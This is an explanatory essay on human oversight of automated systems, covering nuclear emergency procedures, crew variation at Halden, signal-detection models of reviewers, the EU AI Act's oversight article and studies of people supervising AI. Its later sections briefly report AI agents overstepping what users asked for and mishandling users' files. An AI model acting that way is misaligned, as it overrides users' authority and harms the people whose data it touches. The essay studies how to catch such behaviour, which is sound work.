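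One proposal for nuclear plants is that operators protect ten *safety functions*, the jobs that must be done to keep the core from melting and radioactive material from escaping. A crew that can't identify the event can still see that a function is failing and try another way to restore it, since plants generally have at least two ways of performing each function.

The NRC required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures. According to NRC's *Task I.C*, all four US reactor vendors reanalysed accidents and submitted new technical guidelines, and the NRC published its final guidance on preparing the procedures in September 1982. When analysts estimated the value of upgrading plant procedures in general, they assumed that operations staff would make 30% fewer errors, a figure nobody had measured. With that assumption, their estimate of core-melt frequency at a pressurized water reactor fell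 from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 reactor-years. Emergency procedures accounted for about three-quarters of the benefit.

The new procedures are *symptom-based*, meaning that operators act on measured conditions. Westinghouse's version has six critical safety functions: keeping the nuclear reaction shut down, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building, and keeping the right amount of water in the system. While part of the crew works through the procedure for the event they think they have, someone repeatedly checks all six functions using *status trees*, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings. Each tree ends in a colour that shows how urgent the problem is.

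Crews also use the colours to settle disagreements about what to do first. In an example from *Q46 — CSF Priority Implementation*, a page of study notes for operators' licensing exams, two functions are purple and the heat sink is red. The crew must deal with the heat sink first, even if they are convinced the real problem is elsewhere.

Moses and Shamo's notation helps to state what such a procedure can achieve. Let *o*(*s*) again be the information available when the plant is in state *s*, and let *g*(*o*) be the action that the procedure prescribes for that information. The procedure works for every mental model if

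**for every state *s* that could occur, *g*(*o*(*s*)) is safe in *s*, and the crew carry it out in time.**

This condition does not include the crew's diagnosis. But it fails if two states that need different actions look the same, or if the crew don't do what the procedure prescribes or do it too late.

### One function, step by step

A shut-down reactor keeps producing heat, so the steam generators still need water. Rochester Gas and Electric's *Response to Loss of Secondary Heat Sink*, a procedure used at the Ginna plant in New York State around 1990, covers what to do when the steam generators don't get enough.

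| Stage | What the crew check | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Has the minimum emergency feedwater flow failed to appear after a shutdown, or is the heat sink tree red? | Start this procedure |
| Step 1 | Is the reactor's pressure higher than the pressure in the intact steam generators? | If not, leave this procedure, usually for the one on loss of coolant |
| Step 2 | Are both steam generator levels above 35 inches, and is the pressurizer below 2,335 psi? | If not, go straight to step 11 |
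| Steps 3–8 | Is water reaching a steam generator? | Try the auxiliary, main, standby and condensate pumps in turn |
| Steps 9–10 | Has the level in at least one steam generator recovered? | If so, return to the earlier procedure. If no flow is confirmed either, repeat the step 2 check, then go back to step 1 or on to step 11 |
| Steps 11–13 | Is an injection pump running, and are the relief valves open? | Cool the core by "bleed and feed" |
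| Steps 23–34 | Is a steam generator working again, and is the reactor cooling? | Stop the injection pumps one at a time, close the relief valves, and move to the procedure for ending injection |

Suppose one operator thinks the auxiliary pumps have lost power and another thinks a valve is shut. They check the water tank, the power supply and the valves in step 3, whichever operator is right. If neither is right, they go on to the next source of water. Similarly, a crew who have missed a large leak will still find a problem in step 1, because the reactor's pressure will be too low.

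Bleed and feed is the last resort. The crew inject cold water into the reactor and let hot water and steam out through the pressurizer's relief valves. They deliberately create the kind of leak that destroyed the core at Three Mile Island, but with the injection running. A caution before step 11 requires them to carry out the next three steps quickly.

The exit contains the clearest correction to the belief that misled the crew in 1979, that a high pressurizer level means plenty of water. With three injection pumps running, operators may stop one only if the level is above 13% and the water leaving the core is more than 35 °F below its boiling point. If the reactor's pressure is above 1,625 psi, any temperature below boiling meets the second condition. At 1,000 psi, for example, water boils at about 546 °F. If it leaves the core at 540 °F, the margin is only about 6 degrees, so the pump has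 to stay on however high the level is. An operator following this rule would keep the pump on even while still believing that a high level means plenty of water.

The procedure also accounts for inaccurate instrument readings. If pressure in the containment building rises above 4 psi, the minimum steam generator level in step 2 increases from 35 to 110 inches, because instruments are less accurate in hot, steamy surroundings.

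Operators still have to do some diagnosis. Rochester Gas and Electric warned crews not to use the procedure if the flow was low because an operator had reduced it, so crews had to know why it was low. Operators also have to read the entry condition carefully. At another plant, according to the study notes *EOP-FRHS-1 — Response to Loss of Secondary Heat Sink*, the heat sink tree leads to this procedure only if the level in every steam generator is low *and* the total flow is too small. The notes warn candidates about relying on the low levels alone.

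### The safety engineer and the safety display

After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required an engineer, called the *shift technical advisor*, on every shift. The advisor does not work the controls, so they can watch the safety functions while the operators are busy with pumps and valves. The role is useful because the advisor took no part in the original diagnosis, whereas an operator who has spent ten minutes acting on a theory has reasons to keep it, as the pilots at Kegworth did. In 1985 the NRC allowed plants to combine the role with that of a senior operator, which saves a post but makes the advisor less independent.

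The task force had recommended a plant safety status display, and the NRC later required a *safety parameter display system*. It gathers in one place the few readings that show the state of the safety functions. Malone and colleagues had found that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels behind them, so just putting the important readings together was an improvement.

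Neither measure makes a crew follow the procedure. On 9 June 1985, Davis-Besse lost all feedwater to its steam generators. The procedure called for a form of bleed and feed, but the shift supervisor held off because it would have spread radioactive water through the containment building and he expected to have feedwater back soon. The safety display was out of service. The operators restored feedwater in time, partly by sending people to work on the pumps by hand. Another supervisor who agreed with him about the steam generators might still have opened the valves, because of a different view of how much harm that would do or how soon the pumps would start.

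### How much crews still differ

The best evidence on this comes from a full control room simulator at Halden in Norway. The *International HRA Empirical Study* compared methods of predicting human failures with what crews did in the simulator. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each handled two versions of a broken steam generator tube. Reactor water leaks through the break, and the crew have to work out which steam generator is affected and isolate it. All the crews used the same symptom-based procedures.

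| | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence of the broken tube | Radiation alarms and a rising level | A rising level only, after a steam line had also broken |
| Fastest crew | About 10 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Slowest crew | About 21 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| Study's time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Crews over the limit | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

Even in the easier version, the slowest crew took twice as long as the fastest. Crews read at different speeds, stopped for discussion at different points, and moved between procedures at different moments. In the harder version, the steps that normally send crews to the right procedure relied largely on radiation readings they didn't have. Crews had to notice the rising level and find another way to that procedure, so the result depended much more on each crew's understanding.

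A later part of the harder version closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. After the crews used a relief valve to lower the pressure, it stayed partly open. For seven crews, the indicator showed the valve as closed, and none of them ordered the backup valve shut within the five minutes allowed. For the other seven, the indicator showed it as open, and all of them gave the order in time. The two groups differed in *o*, the information on the screen, while their mental models were presumably about equally good.

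The researchers also ran a total loss of feedwater scenario with ten crews. In the harder version, false level readings in two steam generators kept the condition for starting bleed and feed from clearly appearing, and most crews started it too late. When a procedure relies on measurements, wrong measurements will mislead everyone who follows it.

The Halden crews used computer screens that differed from their own control room, and the researchers chose the time limits, so the failure rates can't be carried over to a real plant. A follow-up study avoided the first problem by using a US plant's own training simulator, with Halden researchers helping to collect the data. In one scenario, the reactor's coolant pumps lost the cooling for their seals, and all four crews in the study were too slow to stop the pumps and restore the cooling. Four crews are too few to give a useful failure rate, but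 the result makes it harder to blame the Halden failures on unfamiliar screens.

### Time available and time required

Before a plant relies on a manual action in its safety case, the NRC expects it to show that the time available exceeds the time required, with a margin for whatever the estimates leave out. The *time available* runs from the start of the event until the action would come too late, and engineers calculate it from the physics of the plant. The *time required* covers everything the crew must do, from noticing the cue and choosing the response to walking to a valve and confirming that the action worked.

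The size of the margin depends on how much crews vary. Suppose, for illustration, that the time required is spread log-normally, so that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A few crews then take much longer than the rest, as in the Halden results. Let the median be 10 minutes and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5. The time within which a given share of crews finish is

**10 × e^(0.5 × *z*) minutes,**

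where *z* is the matching point on the standard bell curve. For 95% of crews *z* is 1.645, which gives about 23 minutes. For 99% it is 2.326, which gives about 32.

If the time available is 20 minutes, twice the median, *z* is ln(20/10) ÷ 0.5, or about 1.39, and about 8% of crews finish too late. The NRC's 2007 guide to manual actions during fires records expert opinion in favour of making the time available about twice the time shown in a demonstration. With this much variation, a factor of two would be enough only if the plant could accept a failure in about one case in twelve. If the standard deviation were 0.3 instead, the same factor would leave about 1% of crews too slow.

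The same 8% can come from a very different workforce. Suppose 90% of crews understand the situation quickly and have a median of 9 minutes, while the other 10% start with a wrong idea and have a median of 25, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 0.4% of the quick crews and 77% of the slow ones miss the limit, or about 8% overall. The slow crews account for about 96% of these failures. A clearer cue, or a step that leads crews to the right action whatever they first thought, would therefore help a great deal, while practising the action until everyone is a minute faster would help very little.

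A single demonstration can't distinguish these cases, because a crew picked at random from the second workforce would probably be a quick one. If the designer can't shorten the time required or lengthen the time available, the action has to be automatic.

### When the authors did not foresee the situation

Critics of strict procedure-following argue that it trains people to read steps instead of thinking, and leaves them helpless when the steps don't fit. Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis tested part of this in a 1994 study for the NRC. They put up to 11 crews from each of two plants through difficult simulated emergencies (a leak outside the containment building and a loss of heat sink), for 38 runs in total. The crews had detailed procedures, but in a number of runs they had to work out what was happening and plan a response because the procedures did not fully cover the situation.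 So a plant that trained its operators only to follow steps would lose diagnostic and planning skills it needs.

Operators can also follow a rule correctly and get a bad result. On 11 March 2011, after the earthquake in Japan, operators at Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant switched a cooling system on and off to keep the reactor from cooling faster than their procedure allowed. The system happened to be off when the tsunami flooded the plant. The flood cut the power, so the operators could not tell whether the system was working. Symptom-based procedures are of little use without instrument readings. The crew later connected car batteries to restore some instruments.

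Defenders of procedures can reply that the limit on cooling was sensible for an earthquake and that nobody in the control room could have known what was coming. In terms of the tolerance requirement, the tsunami was outside *D*, the range of disturbances the plant was built to withstand, and giving the operators more freedom would not have changed that. Defenders can also point out that the crew at Three Mile Island used their own judgement when they overrode the automatic injection, and the core partly melted.

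The nuclear industry has responded by making instructions less strict as an accident gets worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Accident Management Programmes for Nuclear Power Plants* distinguishes emergency procedures, which are meant to prevent serious fuel damage, from severe accident guidelines, which are meant to limit the consequences when such damage is imminent. The guidelines leave more to their users' judgement.

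That is a reasonable division, but it doesn't help a crew in the Halden position, whose fuel is undamaged and whose procedure depends on a reading they lack. Giving each important decision more than one cue would help them more, so that a rising level can send a crew to the same step as a radiation alarm. Stating the purpose of each step also helps. A crew who know that a step is meant to stop the leak into the steam generator can recognise when it hasn't, and look for another way to stop it.

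### Procedures on a screen

Newer control rooms display procedures on computer screens. The simplest systems show only the text, while more capable ones fetch the readings and mark whether a condition is met. Some can also carry out a series of steps once an operator approves. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, use computerised procedures. For the European EPR design, EDF Energy bases its emergency procedures on a "state oriented approach", in which the plant's measured state determines what the crew do.

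A computer can check all the safety functions every second and never skips a line. That should remove some of the variation between crews, especially variation caused by reading speed and losing their place. But automatic checking doesn't correct false readings. If the valve's indicator falsely shows "closed", the computer will mark the step as complete, and a crew who see a tick beside it may be less likely to look at the pipe's temperature than a crew who had to check the step themselves. The designer can have the software compare each important reading with a second, independent one and show the crew when they disagree.

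Putting the procedure on individual screens also changes how operators keep track of the crew's progress. With a paper procedure, one person usually reads the steps aloud and the others answer, so everyone hears which step the crew is on and what they have found. If each operator can follow the procedure alone, the crew may need a rule for announcing decisions, or a large shared display of the current step.

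Some new reactors go further and are designed to need as few operator actions as possible. The NRC has accepted a plan by NuScale, a US company, for a crew of three to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room without a separate shift technical advisor. The main argument for the plan is that the reactors cool themselves after a fault without help from the crew. If that holds, differences between the operators' mental models matter much less in the accidents the designers analysed. In any other accident, three people would have to work out what was happening while watching as many as twelve reactors.

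## Sharing oversight among people who judge differently

A crew watching several reactors that mostly run themselves has to decide when to step in. Two supervisors can understand the same instrument readings equally well and still decide differently, because one is more willing to interrupt a system that may be working properly.

Suppose a hospital sends the readings from all its infusion pumps to one room. A computer picks out unusual infusions, and a nurse decides whether to stop each one. A few are faulty, meaning the patient is getting the wrong dose, and the rest are sound.

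### Ability and willingness

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to spot a problem from the willingness to act on a suspicion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems, but the theory applies to any supervisor.

Imagine that each infusion leaves the nurse with an impression of how suspicious it looks, expressed as a number. For sound infusions, these numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0. For faulty ones, they follow a bell curve of the same width centred on *d′*. The further apart the curves are, the better the nurse can tell the two kinds apart, so *d′* measures ability. The nurse stops every infusion that looks more suspicious than a personal threshold *t*. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1,

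**share of faults caught = Φ(*d′* − *t*), and share of sound infusions stopped = Φ(−*t*),**

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

The table compares three nurses who all have a *d′* of 2. The last two columns assume 1,000 unusual infusions, of which 10 are faulty.

| Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms on sound infusions | Faults missed out of 10 | Needless stops out of 990 |
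|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 0.7 | 305 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 1.6 | 157 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 3.1 | 66 |

A manager who counted only missed faults might send the third nurse for retraining, although she can tell a faulty infusion from a sound one as well as her colleagues can.

Any of these thresholds could be the best one, depending on the costs. Let π be the share of infusions that are faulty, and let a missed fault be *M* times as bad as a needless stop. The threshold with the lowest total cost is

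***t* = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − π)/(π*M*)] ÷ *d′*.**

If 1% of infusions are faulty, a threshold of 0.5 is best when a missed fault is about 269 times as bad as a needless stop, 1.0 is best when it is 99 times as bad, and 1.5 when it is about 36 times as bad. Nurses who agree on this ratio, *M*, can still choose different thresholds because they disagree about how common faults are. With *M* at 99, the three thresholds would suit fault rates of about 2.7%, 1% and 0.4%.

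The hospital can bring the thresholds closer together by telling nurses the actual fault rate and how many needless stops it will accept. To raise *d′*, it has to give them better evidence or teach them what faults look like.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

**share that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).**

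When *p* is 20%, both reviewers miss the same case 4% of the time if their misses are independent, but 12% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. The next table also assumes that each reviewer alone raises false alarms on 10% of sound cases, and that their false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

| Who can stop the infusion | Correlation | Missed faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | – | 20% | 10% |
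| Either of two reviewers | 0 | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two reviewers | 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Only both together | 0 | 36% | 1% |
| Only both together | 0.5 | 28% | 5.5% |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before a stop leads to more missed faults than relying on one. People can easily overlook this because requiring two signatures seems safer.

Letting either reviewer stop the infusion adds false alarms, but if the reviewers' impressions are independent, it works better than telling a single nurse to be more cautious. Two nurses with a *d′* of 2 and thresholds of 1.0 would together catch 97.5% of faults and raise false alarms on 29% of sound infusions. One such nurse with a threshold of 0.5 would raise slightly more false alarms and catch only 93% of faults. If the two nurses always formed the same impression, the second would add nothing.

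Reviewers are more likely to miss the same problems when they look at the same misleading screen or have taken the same course. This also happens when the second reviewer knows what the first decided, so reviewers should record their judgements before they talk.

### When different mental models help

Suppose two nurses check for two equally common faults, the wrong unit on the pump and the wrong strength of drug in the syringe. Nurse A has often used pumps that switch units, and misses 2% of unit faults but 38% of strength faults. Nurse B used to work in the pharmacy, and misses 38% of unit faults but only 2% of strength faults, so each nurse misses 20% of faults overall.

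If the nurses miss faults independently within each kind, two nurses like A would both miss 0.38², or about 14%, of strength faults and almost no unit faults, which is about 7% overall. A and B would both miss 0.02 × 0.38, or less than 1%, of each kind.

In general, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be two reviewers' chances of missing a given kind of fault. Averaged over all kinds, according to how common each is,

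**share that both miss = average *m*₁ × average *m*₂ + covariance of *m*₁ and *m*₂.**

The covariance is positive when the reviewers find the same faults difficult, and negative when each is good at finding the faults the other tends to miss. Two people with identical mental models can't have a negative covariance, so if each misses 20% of the faults, at least 4% will get past both.

A less accurate reviewer can therefore be the better partner. Suppose nurse C misses 58% of unit faults and 2% of strength faults, or 30% overall. Together, A and C miss only about 1% of faults, far fewer than two nurses like A would.

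*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that using AI as a second reviewer can improve safety even if the AI misses many hazards, provided it catches those that people overlook. According to the paper, an advisory AI's errors should be largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention, but a designer would have to measure this for each task. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives a small example of complementary checking. AI agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human scientist often noticed results that made no scientific sense. The scientist detected 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third.

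Different mental models are a disadvantage when a task needs everyone to be right. If two people each choose the correct action 80% of the time, both are correct in 64% of cases when their errors are independent, and in 72% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Correlated errors therefore make it easier to act together, even though they weaken checking. It makes sense to choose people with different mental models to search for faults, and people with matching ones to carry out a procedure together.

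### Agreement and accuracy in teams

Researchers who study *team mental models* examine whether teams do better when their members understand the work in the same way. But members can agree and still be wrong. Two nurses might both believe that every pump uses milligrams, and operators at Three Mile Island shared the mistaken belief that the reactor had too much water.

In 2010, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined the results of 65 studies of how knowledge is organised and distributed within teams. Its overall correlation with team performance was 0.38. They also separated several kinds of team knowledge:

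| What the studies measured | Correlation with team performance |
|---|---|
| Members' mental models agree with one another | 0.30 |
| Members' mental models match a correct one | 0.34 |
| Members know different things, and know who knows what | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.30 means agreement accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance. The likely ranges for agreement (0.22 to 0.38) and accuracy (0.26 to 0.42) overlap heavily, so the meta-analysis can't show that accuracy matters more. For agreement and accuracy combined, the correlation was 0.52 in project teams but only 0.25 in action teams, the category closest to flight and control room crews.

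Newer studies have not confirmed the advantage of knowing who knows what. When *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) added them to the analysis, similar or shared knowledge was more strongly related to performance, while distributed knowledge was more strongly related to how members worked together. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a later meta-analysis, found that team knowledge matters most when a team has little other support, such as good leadership, structure or technology.

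These findings are also correlations, and teams may come to understand their work in the same way because they have succeeded together. The findings support teaching a crew who does what and who knows what, but they don't justify training every reviewer to look for the same faults.

### Who may stop, and who may resume?

The designer has to settle four things before people disagree. For the pump, the rules might be:

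| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may stop the infusion | Any nurse, without asking anyone |
| Who may resume it | Two nurses who have separately checked the unit, the rate and the syringe |
| Who settles a disagreement | A doctor or pharmacist who checks the pump before hearing either opinion |
| What happens meanwhile | The pump stays off, and a nurse stays with the patient and can give other pain relief |

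Either reviewer should be able to stop the system alone, so that one can act when the other misses a problem. Resuming should be harder, because the person who wants to restart may still hold the mistaken belief that caused the problem. The Ethiopian Airlines crew, for example, appear to have reconnected the electric trim while the fault was still present. If each nurse would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous restarts, requiring two independent approvals would lower this to 4%. However, a patient whose pump was working properly would wait longer for pain relief.

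These rules work only if the system can wait safely. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and at Three Mile Island the dangerous action was reducing the flow of emergency cooling water. The designer must therefore choose a holding state from which the machine can still recover, as with the fallback actions of a limit function. If no state is safe for long, the rules also need a deadline and an action to take when it passes.

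Letting the most senior person settle every disagreement is quick, but it leaves that person's blind spots unchecked. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an alternative in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues compared the independent tie-break with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. The independent tie-break was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

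People usually stuck with their own judgment when AI advice contradicted it. They adopted the advice in 34% of cases when it was right and in 20% when it was wrong. By the usual signal detection formula, these rates give a *d′* of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad. They were also strongly reluctant to take either.

Suppose a person and an AI system are each right 80% of the time, independently. Both are right in 64% of cases, and they disagree in 32%. If a second person who is also right 80% of the time settles the disagreements, the final decision is right in 64% + 0.8 × 32%, or about 90%, of cases. If the first person settles them instead, handling contrary advice at the rates above, the final decision is right in only about 82%.

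When the AI was wrong, the tie-break was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The tie-break was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If an AI system's rare errors are fatal, higher average accuracy may not justify using the tie-break. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

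### What European law asks of people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
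- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

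According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

The Act requires two people but doesn't require that they judge differently, and their misses may be highly correlated if both look at the same poor photograph. Overseers can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators might check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but regulators would need an experiment to estimate how many overseers would press it in time.

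### How much overseers of AI differ

Overseers who seem equally good may differ greatly once the AI makes a mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
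|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The spread in the radiologists' results was about 26 percentage points when the suggestions were wrong, but only two or three points when they were correct. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would therefore have wrongly concluded that it hardly mattered who was on duty. The experimenters deliberately made errors frequent, so the figures don't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

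Programmers also differ in how well they catch an AI's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write six short programs with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

Beginners fixed 17% of these silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In 79% of the tasks where participants left the defect in, they rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5, so a supervisor could not have found the weak reviews by asking people how sure they were.

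People without a technical background disagree about what an agent should be allowed to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through 18 simulated everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Among the 34 people who had to approve every action, 12 let the agent read their recent bank transactions and 22 refused. Thirty approved a call to the airport, but only seven approved a public post saying they were travelling.

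This group blocked 60% of the seven actions. Another group decided only the cases an AI reviewer passed to them, and blocked 54%. A third group set rules in advance and blocked only 40%, mainly because most of their rules required the agent to ask, and they then approved its requests. All three groups felt highly in control. Yan counted everything outside the original request as overreach, although some people may have welcomed the extra help. The signal detection model can't separate ability from willingness here, because people had different ideas of what counted as a fault.

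People can rely on an AI too much or too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where a person first disagreed with the AI. It measures *over-reliance* as how often the person switches to the AI's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* as how often they don't switch when it is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used slightly different measures to study quiz teams that could consult two AI systems. A strong team relied on the AI too little and a weak team too much, while middling teams had the best balance. Teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AI systems agreed on the wrong answer. They treated this agreement as strong evidence, which is a mistake if the two systems tend to make the same errors.

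### What explanations, delays and training did

Explanations have not reliably made overseers more alike. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when participants saw only the AI's answer, tutors were more likely than members of the public to answer wrongly despite a correct AI suggestion. The difference was no longer significant when the AI also gave written reasoning, but it returned when the AI added highlighting to that reasoning. Across 16 sets of results, Berger and colleagues found that explaining advice made no clear difference to people's ability to judge it or their willingness to take it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

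Delays can reduce over-reliance, but some people benefit more than others. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people think before using an AI's advice, for instance by making them wait for it. This reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but it helped people who enjoy demanding mental work the most, so it may have widened the gap between participants. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A forced wait still might not have helped, because a beginner who doesn't know what to look for could spend the extra five minutes repeating the same basic checks.

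People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult answers without them. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

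Showing people their own mistakes looks more promising. The programmers resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they saw the results of their first three tasks. Practice may explain part of the improvement. The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between.

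Changing who decides narrowed the spread more clearly. In the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare people of different ability, the independent tie-break beat AI advice by 8 percentage points for the weakest third of decision-makers, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the strongest. But when the tie-breaker came from the weakest third, results were slightly worse than with AI advice, so a hospital would do well to reserve its best diagnosticians for disputed cases.

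### Does human oversight mainly shift the blame?

Some critics think that putting a person in charge of an automated system protects the organisation more than the public. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight can make faulty algorithms look acceptable, since people are mostly unable to provide that oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations often adopt AI to improve on human experts and then ask those same experts to catch its errors.

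Current practice with AI agents gives the critics some support. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files, so anyone who approved it had formally consented without a real chance to judge it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would at least help people save their attention for those that can't be undone.

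Oversight works in some cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites operators who caught automated systems' errors, and the Halden crews dealt with the open relief valve in time when its indicator was correct.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, have enough self-control to act on a decision, and intend to prevent harm. The Halden crews who failed because their indicator was false presumably met every requirement except the second, and being conscientious could not have made up for that. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output and need to supervise it while it works. Supervising this way gives them more information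 but takes more of their attention.

The critics are therefore right about any overseer who lacks one of the four, and having a job title or a stop button doesn't show that someone has them all. If a syringe contains a drug at twice the strength recorded in the pump, a nurse in the monitoring room who sees only the pump's figures cannot tell. The hospital should not count her as a safeguard against that fault or hold her responsible for missing it.

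## Testing with people who differ, and keeping the evidence current

A hospital can set up a simulated ward and count how many nurses stop a painkiller overdose in time. Suppose it tests fifteen nurses from the ward that has used the pumps longest, and all fifteen succeed. The hospital has learned little about an agency nurse who has only used milligram pumps, because nobody like her took part. Even among the fifteen nurses' own colleagues, the result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in five.

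### Choosing participants for what they might believe

Designers don't know what mental models people hold until they have watched or questioned them, but they can recruit people by the things that shape those models.

| What to vary | Why it matters | Whom to include in a test of the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | People forget or merge rules they rarely need | A nurse in her first month and one with ten years on the ward |
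| Earlier systems | People carry rules over from other machines | A nurse whose last ward had milligram-only pumps |
| Training route | A colleague may pass on shortcuts and leave out exceptions | An agency nurse who learned from whoever was on shift |
| Recency of practice | Knowledge fades | A nurse back from a year's leave |
| Role | People see different parts of the system | A nurse who starts infusions, and one who only takes them over |

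Two levels of each of the five factors would give 32 combinations, more than most designers can test. A more practical approach is to start from the beliefs in the safety analysis and ask who is most likely to hold each one. For example, nurses whose pumps run day and night are the most likely to believe that a pump keeps its unit after any stop. The designer should also include a few people who match none of the listed beliefs, since they may hold one nobody has thought of.

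### How aircraft makers choose pilots

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) is voluntary guidance for tests in which pilots fly a realistic scenario. Its procedure is roughly this:

1. Decide which characteristics matter for the feature under test. Language background matters for the wording of a label, but not for whether pilots can reach a switch.
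2. Include pilots close to the minimum flight hours for the aircraft and pilots with more than 3,000 hours, and mix captains with first officers.
3. If reach or strength matters on an airliner, include people near 5 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in tall.
4. Choose the type of pilot. In GAMA's example, early development starts with the company's own test pilots and turns to airline pilots last. For certification the order is reversed.
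5. Recruit at least three to five crews, and more than three if the design is very new or complex.
6. Define the qualifications they need, and train them on the equipment before the test.

A test pilot who helped develop the design or the scenarios should not be a participant. GAMA also recommends bringing in airline pilots as early as practical, while the design is still easy to change. When only one pilot's response matters, a "confederate" who follows a script can take the other seat and be paired with three to five different pilots in turn.

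These steps would produce a far more varied group than a company's own test pilots. But hours and job titles are only indirect signs of what people believe, and GAMA's list of characteristics doesn't include how recently a pilot has practised. GAMA also wants the training in the last step to be thorough enough that nobody can blame a pilot's mistake on poor preparation. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it means the test measures pilots when their knowledge is freshest. To find out what they forget in a year, a designer has to test some of them again a year later, without a refresher.

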